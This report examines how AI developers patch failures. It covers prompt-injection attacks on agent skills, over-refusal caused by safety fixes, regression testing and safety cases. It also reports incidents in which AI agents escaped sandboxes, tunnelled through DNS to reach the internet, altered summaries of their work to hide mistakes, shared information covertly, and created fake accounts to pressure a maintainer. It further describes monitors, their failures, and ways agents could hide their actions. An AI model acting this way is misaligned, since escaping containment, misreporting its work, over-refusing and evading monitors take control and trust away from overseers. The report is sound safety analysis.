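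In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents. An agent can load a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts for a particular job, often from a public catalogue. The team built a tool that finds security weaknesses in skills and proposes small changes to remove them. They then attacked five popular skills that the tool had flagged, before and after patching them, using six models as the agent.

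The attacks succeeded in 13 of 30 runs with the original skills and in 3 of 30 with the patched ones. In one of the three, the patch correctly told the agent to show the user a warning and wait for agreement, but the model ignored the instruction and carried on. In the other two, the patch put a prohibition in the skill's troubleshooting section, which the models never reached because they went straight to the main task.

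There was already reason to doubt that a warning would be enough. With two of the unpatched skills, all six models described the attack as suspicious or unsafe, but some went ahead with it anyway.

A few small edits reduced the number of successful attacks by ten, which is a good result. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether failures would appear elsewhere, because the team designed it to test whether the patches stopped the attacks they had prepared. It also involved only five skills. All three remaining failures came from two DeepSeek models, so a patch that works for one model may not work for another.

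Mecca and colleagues conclude that a patch should change an instruction or command that the agent reaches during its normal work. Developers can often go further and put the restriction outside the model. For example, if the payment system requires approval, an agent that ignores an instruction to wait for it still can't complete the payment.

### The record in software security

Software companies have been patching for much longer than AI companies, and Google's Project Zero has studied how well they do it. The team looks for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Stone (2022) reviewed the 18 zero-days that attackers were known to have used in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days attackers had used in 2021.

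Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that the share for the whole of 2022 was 17 out of 41, or just over 40%. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) gives 25% for 2020, but it counted flaws "closely related" to ones already made public, so the two shares may not be strictly comparable.

Project Zero blames patches that don't fully fix the root cause. Beer (2022) adds that attackers choose the easiest route. If a company blocks only the route in the report, attackers may find it easier to reach the same flaw another way than to look for a new flaw. Companies can also undo their own fixes. iTnews' *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse* (2022) describes a flaw in the engine behind Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers used it as a zero-day in 2022.

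Stone's review is the best evidence for the whack-a-mole argument, since it shows the same underlying faults coming back in large numbers. But her criticism is of bad patches. She thought that more thorough ones, along with regression tests, which check that old faults haven't returned, could have prevented at least half of the cases she reviewed.

The figures also don't mean that half of all patches fail. Project Zero started with flaws that attackers had exploited and worked backwards, so it didn't count the patches that attackers never got around, and there may be many more of those. If a patch properly closes a flaw and an attacker has to find a genuinely new one, the patch has at least made the attack harder.

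A software engineer can often find the faulty lines of code and search for the same mistake elsewhere, but an AI developer will find it much harder to locate the weights responsible for flattery. AI developers have an advantage in releasing fixes, because a company that hosts its own model can update it for everyone at once. By contrast, when Beer wrote in November 2022, the makers of Pixel, Samsung and Xiaomi phones had not yet passed on available fixes for flaws in the phones' graphics software.

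### When repeated patching converges

A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose a product starts with ten faults, and each fix leaves behind or creates r new ones on average, which the developer then has to fix as well. If r is less than one, the expected number of fixes is:

10 / (1 − r)

The developer needs ten fixes if r is zero, 20 if r is 0.5, and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is one or more, the expected number of fixes is infinite. The whack-a-mole argument depends on r being at least one, and its premises don't establish that.

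Nobody seems to have measured r for an AI product. It should be lower when a patch covers a whole family of failures, as the best classifier in *Rapid Response* did, and when the developer keeps testing for old faults. It should be higher when a patch covers only the reported wording, or only one of the places where people can use the model. The Project Zero shares aren't estimates of r because they leave out most of the patches that worked.

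The model also assumes that only fixes add new faults, but developers keep releasing new versions, which add faults too. If releases add five faults a month and r is 0.5, the developer will settle at ten fixes a month and never finish. This may describe Grok better than whack-a-mole does. Most of its later failures came from new changes or other features, so better checks before release would have helped more than better patches.

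Repeated patching is less likely to make a system safe when people are attacking it. With ordinary users, fixing the most common faults prevents most of the harm, even if rare ones remain. An attacker searches for the remaining faults and may share them with others. Patching can still work if each new attack takes more effort to find than the last, but a drop in user complaints doesn't show whether that is happening.

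Even when patching converges, the developer learns about each fault from at least one failure. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Rapid Response works best when individual failures do little harm, and that relying on it alone may be inadequate when a single reply could do a great deal of harm. Twenty rude replies may be acceptable if they lead to a good filter, but twenty conversations like the one the man's sister found would not be, so the chatbot company can't rely on user reports to find the rest of its faults.

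## What goes wrong when an incident becomes a test that later versions must pass?

Developers usually use regression tests to find out before anyone else if a reported failure comes back. They keep the input that caused the failure, run it on every later version, and hold back any version that fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing such tests from bug reports and support requests, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. A working system should pass nearly all of them, so a drop in the score means that something has broken.

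Old faults do return, as the Safari flaw did. AI coding agents bring them back all the time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through long chains of coding requests. For each model, between 37% and 55% of first failures consisted of breaking something that had worked before. In nearly nine cases out of ten, the agent broke a feature that it had built itself for an earlier request. The agents couldn't see the tests that caught this, so some of them might have avoided the mistake if they had been able to run those tests. (A language model sorted the failures by cause, so the shares are rough.)

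### Turning a conversation into a test

A chatbot can answer the same message well one time and badly the next, so a single replay is a weak test. Suppose the company saves the man's conversation up to just before the bad reply, and the faulty chatbot replies badly there one time in five. If engineers replay the conversation once, the faulty version passes 80% of the time. If they replay it ten times, it still passes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10). They need 14 replays to bring that below 5%.

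They also have to decide what to do with the several hundred replies from the old version of the chatbot. If they keep those replies, they test how the new version continues a conversation that has already drifted. If the new version writes its own replies, the man's later messages may no longer make sense, and a person or another model has to play his part. The company probably needs both tests, since a new version might do well at one and badly at the other.

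Incidents involving agents are even harder to turn into tests. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that an agent's tools may read data that has changed since the incident, and that a retry can change how many times a step runs. Its method records the original run, then executes only the parts under test and uses the recorded results for everything else. On six recorded failures, tests made this way flagged every incident before the fix and passed the fixed code. Six is a small number, but an agent incident can't become a repeatable test without something like this method.

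### Two ways to overfit a fix

Passing the regression test shows that the new version handles one saved input. A developer who fits the fix to that input can still make two mistakes, and often makes both at once.

The fix may be too narrow to catch close variants. The next person may express the man's thought in Spanish, with spelling mistakes, or as a question about a friend.

The fix may also be too broad. Over-blocking means refusing harmless requests because they resemble the harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The self-harm chatbot might turn away a school nurse who asks how to dress a wound, or someone who wants to say that they haven't hurt themselves for a year. If it answers every mention of self-harm with only a helpline number, it will still pass the regression test.

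Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two across the models it tested. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of harmless borderline questions. The benchmark compares different models, so it doesn't show that any particular fix caused the extra refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that safety training could cause them because its examples often open with the same stock refusal, which can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues in a request.

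### Twenty-nine neighbours of each failure

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured both mistakes around individual failures. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak collections and removed duplicates and weak or malformed prompts. They gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models, which produced 122,512 replies. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, picked out 6,380 replies that were unsafe and answered the request. A language model then compared these in pairs to rank them by harmfulness, and people reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50. This left 400 verified failures, in which a specific model had given usable help with something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a fraud.

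For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with different punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- Five harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words.

A good fix makes the model refuse the original prompt and its 19 variants while still answering the ten harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues report a separate percentage for each set.

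They tested four fixes, all of which work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Researchers can compare activations when a model refuses and when it complies, and extract a direction *r* that leads towards refusal. The simplest method, AST, adds this direction to the activations *h* at chosen layers for every prompt:

h′ = h + αr

Here α sets the strength of the push. CAST makes the same change only when the activations look like those of a harmful prompt. AdaSteer varies the push from prompt to prompt and adds an opposing push for harmless requests, while AlphaSteer uses a push designed to vanish on harmless prompts. The main experiment applied all four methods to four models, each from a different developer. The table shows some results for two of those models, along with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

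| Model and fix | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no fix | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% |
| Gemma 4B, no fix | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.40% |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.20% |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.40% |

With CAST, Llama went from refusing about six of every 20 harmful prompts to refusing about 16. But its refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones also rose tenfold, from 2.9% to 29.2%. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who checked for side effects with a general knowledge test would have found almost none. This is probably because CAST acts only on prompts that look harmful, and a general test has few of those.

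AST made Gemma refuse most harmful prompts, but also more than 70% of the harmless ones. Here the MMLU score fell by 17.2 points, so the general test would at least have shown that something was wrong. With AdaSteer, the same model refused slightly more of the harmful prompts and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones, so most of the damage from AST wasn't necessary for safety.

Even without a fix, Llama refused nearly a third of the reworded harmful prompts, although every original was a confirmed failure. Small changes in wording were enough to cause a refusal. When a patched model refuses a variant, a developer therefore has to run the same variant on the unpatched model to find out whether the patch caused the refusal.

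These results have limits. The four main models are small, with three to eight billion parameters, and all four fixes belong to one family of methods. Developers more often retrain a model or add a classifier, and those fixes may behave differently. A further test on the much larger Llama-4-Scout found the same trade-off but a different order of methods. With AST, which was the worst method for harmless prompts on the small models, Scout still answered 94.5% of them. Three of the methods also used about 1,500 harmful prompts per model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer has only one report. The harmless prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones, so ordinary users of the patched Llama would have far fewer than 29% of their prompts refused, unless their work, such as nursing or chemistry, led them to ask similar questions.

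### The same mistake in program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem when they began to automate repairs. Early systems generated many small changes to a faulty program and accepted any that passed the program's tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from three such systems and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. Most amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting a feature stops it from crashing, and the patch passes if no test checks what the feature was supposed to do.

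Researchers call a patch overfitted if it passes the supplied tests without being a good general fix. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, traced overfitting to using the same tests to make a repair and to judge it. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) collects some early overfitting rates, including 92 to 98% for the three systems Qi studied and 73 to 81% for a later set of repair tools on C programs. Yang (2017) describes a filter that used extra, automatically generated tests to remove 321 of 427 overfitted patches. The filter checked only for crashes and memory errors, so it could still miss a patch that made the program give wrong answers without causing either.

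Today's agents write much better patches, but they still overfit. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows how, using a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. A compiler translates a program into instructions, which a virtual machine then runs. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, but it sometimes failed to do so because of a wrong number in its code. When this happened with 15 arguments, the virtual machine read an ordinary value as if it were the array and crashed.

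The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the place where it had crashed, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines had no such check and could still crash. If the first argument happened to be an array, the patched program would unpack it, use the wrong arguments and give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble.

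The benchmark contains 213 repair tasks from 32 real projects. For each task, the agent received one input that crashed the program. Shen and colleagues then tested the agent's patch on other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and on harmless inputs, for which the patched program had to give the same output as a correctly repaired version. On average, the 11 agents stopped the supplied crash in 83.1% of tasks but properly solved 45.3%. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did best, stopping the crash in 97.2% of tasks and properly solving 59.2%.

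About half of the Codex patches that passed the supplied test but failed the fuller ones added a local check near the crash, as in mruby. Another agent avoided a crash by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections, much as the 2015 systems would have. Some patches rejected valid inputs, the software equivalent of over-blocking.

The gap is probably wider here than in everyday repair work, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. But even their fuller tests missed some incomplete fixes. When the researchers read the patches that had passed every test, they found that about 7% of those by Codex left the cause partly unfixed.

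### What 300 passes can show

Suppose the chatbot company writes 300 variations of the man's conversation, trains its classifier on them, and finds that the classifier now catches all 300. How strongly these 300 passed tests support the fix depends on where the cases came from.

Take the good case first, in which the company draws 300 fresh cases at random from the kind it cares about and had no access to them while making the fix. If the classifier misses a share *p* of such cases, the chance that it catches all 300 is:

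(1 − p)^300

With *p* at 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A classifier that missed 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of such a clean result, and the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. (The rule of thumb from the start, three divided by the number of tests, gives the same answer.)

Now suppose the 300 cases are the ones the company used for training. A classifier that had memorised them would score 300 out of 300 even if it could catch nothing else. Since the clean result is about as likely whatever share of new cases the classifier misses, it puts no upper limit on that share. The classifier may have learned something more general, as the best one in *Rapid Response* did, but the company can't tell from these 300 passes.

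A company may make a weaker version of the same error by withholding 300 variations that one language model wrote from one man's conversation. A clean result then limits the failure rate for variations of that sort, but not for what users will write. Anthropic also warns that trials which share a common factor aren't independent, and these variations share both the model that wrote them and the conversation they came from.

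A withheld set also becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it to choose between classifiers. Suppose they try 20 different classifiers, each of which misses 1% of cases, and keep whichever passes all 300. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing by luck. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%. The 95% figure no longer applies once the engineers use the withheld cases to choose a classifier, even if they never trained on those cases.

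Even a proper test of 300 cases may be too small. The chatbot company's limit was one reply encouraging self-harm per 10,000 conversations that mention it. To directly support a claim that the chatbot meets this limit, the company would need about 30,000 fresh conversations with no failures and a reliable way to grade them.

### Writing better tests

The easiest remedy is to set some variants aside before anyone starts on the fix, and to keep them from the engineers and out of the training data. The variants should differ in more than wording. For the chatbot, they should include other languages, other ways of raising the subject, and conversations of very different lengths.

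Variants can also help a developer find the cause. *CONTRAFIX* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair agent that makes small changes to a crashing input until it has two similar versions, one that crashes and one that doesn't, and then compares how the program handles each. In another mruby flaw, a call with 62 arguments ran safely and a call with 63 crashed, which helped the agent trace the crash to the program not reserving enough memory. Of the agent's patches that passed the benchmark's own tests, 58.2% were correct on closer inspection, compared with 31.3% for the strongest rival. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents' failures by turning each proposed explanation into new tests that can confirm it or count against it.

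The chatbot company could do this by hand. If it thinks long conversations make the chatbot too agreeable, it can test the same message about self-harm as the 10th message and as the 300th. It can also write long conversations about something else, such as a man who wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. If the chatbot starts to agree with him as well, the fault isn't specific to self-harm, and a classifier trained on self-harm won't fix it.

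A set of tests that includes an incident should also include similar cases that are harmless. Anthropic learned this with web search. A team that tests only whether a model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's tests included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

Developers can also train on these neighbours to improve the fix, provided they keep separate ones for testing. In a small pilot, *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) retrained a Llama model that answered harmful requests when they were posed as multiple-choice questions. Training on harmful examples alone made it refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. With matching harmless examples added, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to zero on 60 withheld cases, and the model refused none of 60 harmless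 questions. By the arithmetic above, zero out of 60 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for propaganda. Adding such pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals, and the model still refused most harmful requests.

None of these tests shows how often the failure happens in real use. To measure that, the developer has to keep sampling new conversations at random from real traffic, within its privacy rules, and have people grade them. In the chatbot's case, most conversations never mention self-harm, so the company would sample from those that do and make sure to include long ones. Each sample can serve as fresh evidence only once. Once engineers use a failure from it to improve the system, that case becomes another regression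 test.

Each incident adds to the collection of tests, and some tests become less informative over time. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* notes that as models improve, some cases stop separating good versions from bad ones, and it recommends adding new cases from monitoring. A test that every version passes can still be worth keeping to catch regressions if it takes few resources to run, but the developer should stop counting it as evidence that the latest version is safer than the previous one.

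Other tests are worth deleting because they require the wrong behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted 60,780 faults in past code changes and had language models write regression tests for the faulty code. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the models wrote a test that passes only while the fault remains, so correcting the fault would make the test fail. The chatbot company could make the same mistake by hand if, in the week after the incident, it wrote a test that requires the chatbot to give a helpline number and end the conversation. A later version that gave the number and then kept talking to the man would fail that test, even though it might well be better for him.

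## What does it take to reopen the argument and restore its grounds?

Suppose the chatbot company has added its new instruction, retrained its classifier and built a fair set of tests around the man's conversation. It now knows a good deal about one failure, but the company still has to decide whether it can keep claiming that the chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations that mention it.

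In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketch how a developer might begin. In their example, somebody posts a jailbreak on social media. The incident team goes back to the safety case that the developer wrote at release, which may already allow for this possibility, and uses it to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

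The sketch leaves open what to do when the safety case turns out to be wrong. A fuller procedure has six steps:

1. Contain the harm with whatever works fastest.
2. Preserve the evidence before a fix overwrites it.
3. Write down the claim the developer had relied on, and the grounds for it.
4. Find the ground or the step of reasoning that the incident defeats.
5. Trace every other claim that rests on the same ground.
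6. Gather new evidence, weaken the claim, narrow the permitted use, or withdraw the system.

Makers of medical devices have to do something similar by law. Since February 2026, the US quality rules for devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to find the cause of a fault, take corrective action in proportion to the fault's effects, check that the action hasn't made the device less safe, and later review whether it worked. The manufacturer must also remove the causes of faults that haven't happened yet. The industry calls the whole process corrective and preventive action, or CAPA.

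### The chatbot company works through the steps

The company adds the instruction to the system prompt the same day. Nobody knows whether the instruction still works several hundred messages into a conversation, so the company also temporarily ends every conversation at ten messages. Before making either change, an engineer saves the conversation and the exact versions of the model, prompt and classifier. Without those copies, if a replay doesn't reproduce the bad reply, nobody can tell whether the fix worked or the setup was slightly different. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for records of what its agents do, so that nobody can edit them, even by accident.

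A prompt patch would have stopped at the first step. Engineers would have replayed the conversation, seen a helpline number and closed the ticket.

Next, the company uses its launch documents to write down what it had claimed and why. People can easily misremember, and someone may say that everyone always understood the claim to cover only short conversations. If the launch documents don't include that restriction, the company made the broader claim and is accountable for it.

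To find out what failed, clinicians reread a sample of the original test results. They agree with the grades, so the evidence was accurate. The company then looks at real conversations that mention self-harm and finds that 2% of them run past 50 messages. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) It writes new tests. In 2,000 conversations of 50 messages, the chatbot never encourages self-harm. In 500 conversations of 300 messages it does so in 40, and the classifier misses 12 of those. The classifier had caught 98 in 100 in its trial, but all the replies in that trial came from short conversations. The share of conversations in which a bad reply reaches the user is therefore about:

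0.02 × 12/500 = 0.00048

That is nearly five per 10,000 from long conversations alone, and the limit is one. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since many conversations that pass 50 messages never reach 300, but it would have to be almost five times too high for the claim to be true.

Other claims also relied on the assumption that conversations are short. The company had used ten-message tests to conclude that the chatbot doesn't encourage eating disorders, doesn't reinforce delusions and tells people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor. Nobody has complained about these behaviors, but the claims have all lost their support. Testing them in 300-message conversations before anyone gets hurt is what the device rules call preventive action. The new line in the system prompt mentions only self-harm, so it would not address these other risks.

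### Choosing a repair

The evidence shows that the claim is false, so the company has to change the system before it tests again. Suppose it retrains the chatbot on long conversations and lets them account for half the limit, or 0.5 bad replies per 10,000 conversations. Long conversations are 2% of the total, so a bad reply can reach the user in at most 0.25% of them. By the rule of thumb, the company needs 3/0.0025, or 1,200, new long conversations without a failure. If it runs the chatbot and the classifier together in this test, it no longer has to assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

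The objection about cost and delay begins to matter here. If a clinician takes 20 minutes to read a 300-message conversation, reading 1,200 of them takes 400 hours, or two weeks of work for five people. That is much more work than adding a one-line instruction, but much less than reading the 30,000 conversations the company would need if it sampled short and long ones together. The company should also decide in advance how to respond to a single failure, because it will be tempting to explain it away.

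The company could instead weaken its claim to fewer than ten bad replies per 10,000 conversations. The weaker claim would probably be true, but the company approved the release based on a limit of one, so whoever has the authority to withdraw the chatbot has to decide whether they would have released it at ten. Otherwise, the company has only changed the limit to fit the result.

Narrowing the use is quicker. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as covering a system in a given context, and the company can legitimately change that context. It could repeat the classifier's trial at 50 messages, where the new tests found no failures, and then end conversations at that length. It would also need to test what happens when someone starts a new conversation every night, especially if the chatbot keeps information from the previous ones.

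A sensible company might keep the 50-message limit while it retrains the chatbot, and lift the limit only if the 1,200 conversations go well. If it can do neither soon, it should withdraw the chatbot.

### How far does a failure reach?

Tracing is much harder when the evidence is spread over years of logs. Anthropic faced this after four incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which a misconfiguration gave its model Claude access to the open internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. To look for more cases, the company scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. One outside partner had built all four tests, which suggests that the fault lay in that partner's setup rather than throughout Anthropic's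 testing.

The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4).

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, which cites Axios. Most had caused no real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. If each incident took one person a day, 20,000 would occupy about 90 people for a year. Requiring developers to reopen their safety arguments after every incident would therefore be impractical.

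But the developer can reopen the argument once for each ground that fails, rather than once per incident. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, four of which would need only two reviews. In two of the four, models altered summaries of their own work, one to disregard its normal constraints and the other to cover up mistakes. OpenAI found 27 instances in the first case alone, and all of them cast doubt on the assumption that people and other systems can rely on a model's summary of its work. In the other two cases, agents shared information through a software repository or a public file host, which undermines the same claim about isolation that had failed at Hugging Face.

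An incident with a new cause may look like an old one and be put in the wrong group. The developer can guard against this by fully investigating a random sample of incidents from each group.

A developer that expects many incidents can also keep its argument as a dynamic safety case, which is quicker to revise. Each important claim or assumption has a measurement attached, with a limit that triggers a review. The idea comes partly from autonomous vehicles, where engineers call such measurements safety performance indicators. The chatbot company could track the share of conversations that run longer than those it has tested. If the record also shows which claims rest on which grounds, software can list everything that needs review when the measurement crosses its limit. This speeds up the fourth and fifth steps, but only for doubts that the developer anticipated and measured.

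### When is the argument restored?

The company has restored its safety argument when it has explained what caused the failure, tested the repair on cases not used to develop it, and corrected the test that missed the failure.

An explanation of the cause should let the company make predictions. If the company blames the length of the conversation, it should be able to predict when the old version will endorse the restaurant investment and when it won't. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, recommend that investigators test explanations using ablations, in which researchers remove one ingredient of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears, or resampling, in which they rerun the model to see how often it does the same thing.

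Withheld cases show whether the repair works beyond the reported conversation. The corrected test also needs to be checked by running it on the old, faulty chatbot. In 1,200 long conversations, the old version should let through about 29 bad replies. If the corrected test finds none, it is still broken, and a clean result for the repaired chatbot would mean very little.

A developer can sometimes resume part of its work before it has fully explained an incident. In July 2026 AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) first published a report on the incident, then improved its sandboxes and monitoring, and in October published an analysis of why the model did this. AISI maintains that a test environment must prevent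 harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A safety argument built on that principle doesn't depend on the model's motives, so AISI could repair it before finishing the October analysis. The chatbot company can't do the same, because its argument depends heavily on how the chatbot behaves.

Even a fully restored argument may not be very strong. Buhl, Hilton and their co-authors say that nobody yet knows how to write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI. The open problems include how to specify the top claim and how far test results carry over to other conditions, which is the question the chatbot company got wrong.

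### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's conduct after the break-in at Hugging Face is the best public test of how a developer reopens an argument, although the company never described it that way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company says it first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited and safer way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

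It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

This went much further than the response on 5 July, when staff repaired one piece of software. OpenAI began removing vulnerable shared services of the kind the agents had used. It also said it had designed the new controls so that a single breach would not be enough to let a model reach the internet, a claim specific enough that later events could refute it.

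OpenAI also gave new grounds for assuming that staff would notice in time. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the training or evaluation unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

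OpenAI writes that all this involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which is probably cheap by the standards of frontier training. The delays may have cost OpenAI more. OpenAI reduced them by letting each workload restart as soon as it met the new requirements, and moved safety research to the new environments first.

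Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The replay was a regression test on a known incident, whereas the case the new system faced on 20 September was unfamiliar.

### The September pause

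On that day, a research model in training got past the network filters through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The training environment had its own DNS server, and the model routed queries through it to contact a public chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers shut it down by hand, Tom's Hardware reports.

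The monitoring had therefore worked on a case that nobody had used to build it, which is better evidence than the replay. The incident weakened the claim about isolation. OpenAI had said in August only that it had started to introduce the stronger controls, so this run may not have had all of them. Either the controls failed or the company let the run go ahead without them, and both count against the decision to resume. An alert also helps only if somebody can stop the model, an assumption that had attracted little attention before the incident. Stopping the model took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI had set for deciding whether to pause.

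OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place". It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after pausing.

To justify the restart, OpenAI described an exercise in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI concluded that no escape route it had found was both easy for agents to use and hidden from the monitors.

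This claim is much weaker than OpenAI's assumption in July that agents could not get out at all. It allows for an escape route that is difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. It is easier to believe, and the exercise supports it better than three failed escape attempts had supported the restart on 7 July. But it depends more on the monitors and on the ability to stop a run.

The published justification also covers safeguards more fully than alignment, though OpenAI had named both as conditions for resuming training. Neither Asianet Newsable's account of the restart nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions any specific improvement in how the models behave. There may well have been such improvements, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI met the alignment condition.

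### A safety case for each training run

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

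Several of the guidelines match steps in the procedure for reopening an argument. 卜 reports that the developer should have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new software vulnerability. If OpenAI had followed that rule in June, the discovery that agents were using the package service as a message board would have stopped the tests. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) adds that the developer should be able to identify everything it later used a misaligned model for, so that it can remove the effects if necessary. This extends tracing to models, since a company may use one model to grade or train the next.

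In these accounts, the guidelines are more specific about when to stop a run than about what must be true before it restarts. They don't, for example, require the developer to test a repair on new cases or correct the test that missed the fault. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside the company or to the public. They would help a developer training the self-harm chatbot, but not one deciding whether to put it back on sale.

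The guidelines address the worry that the people who wrote the argument will explain the failure away. Once the team behind a run has written its safety case, another employee writes a "dissent report" that lists any flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Buhl, Hilton and their co-authors recommend a similar sequence, in which a red team can send a safety case back to its writer before the decision-maker sees it.

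A veto helps when one leader is worried, but not when all of them want the run to go ahead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, has resigned and argued that AI developers aren't nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that the remedy has to go beyond specific rules and change the culture, and adds that people determined to game a rule will succeed. This is a fair warning about dissent reports, which a team can answer with a paragraph and then ignore, but it is less of a reason to do without them. A written objection at least leaves a record of what the leaders knew, which was hard to establish after July.

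Outside reviewers have less reason to excuse a failure. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

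### OpenAI's argument at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. This is broader than its governance framework in May, which covered models it had deployed externally and only in some cases those it used internally. The table shows how the main claims behind its internal testing have fared.

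| Claim | What defeated it | Repair | Evidence since |
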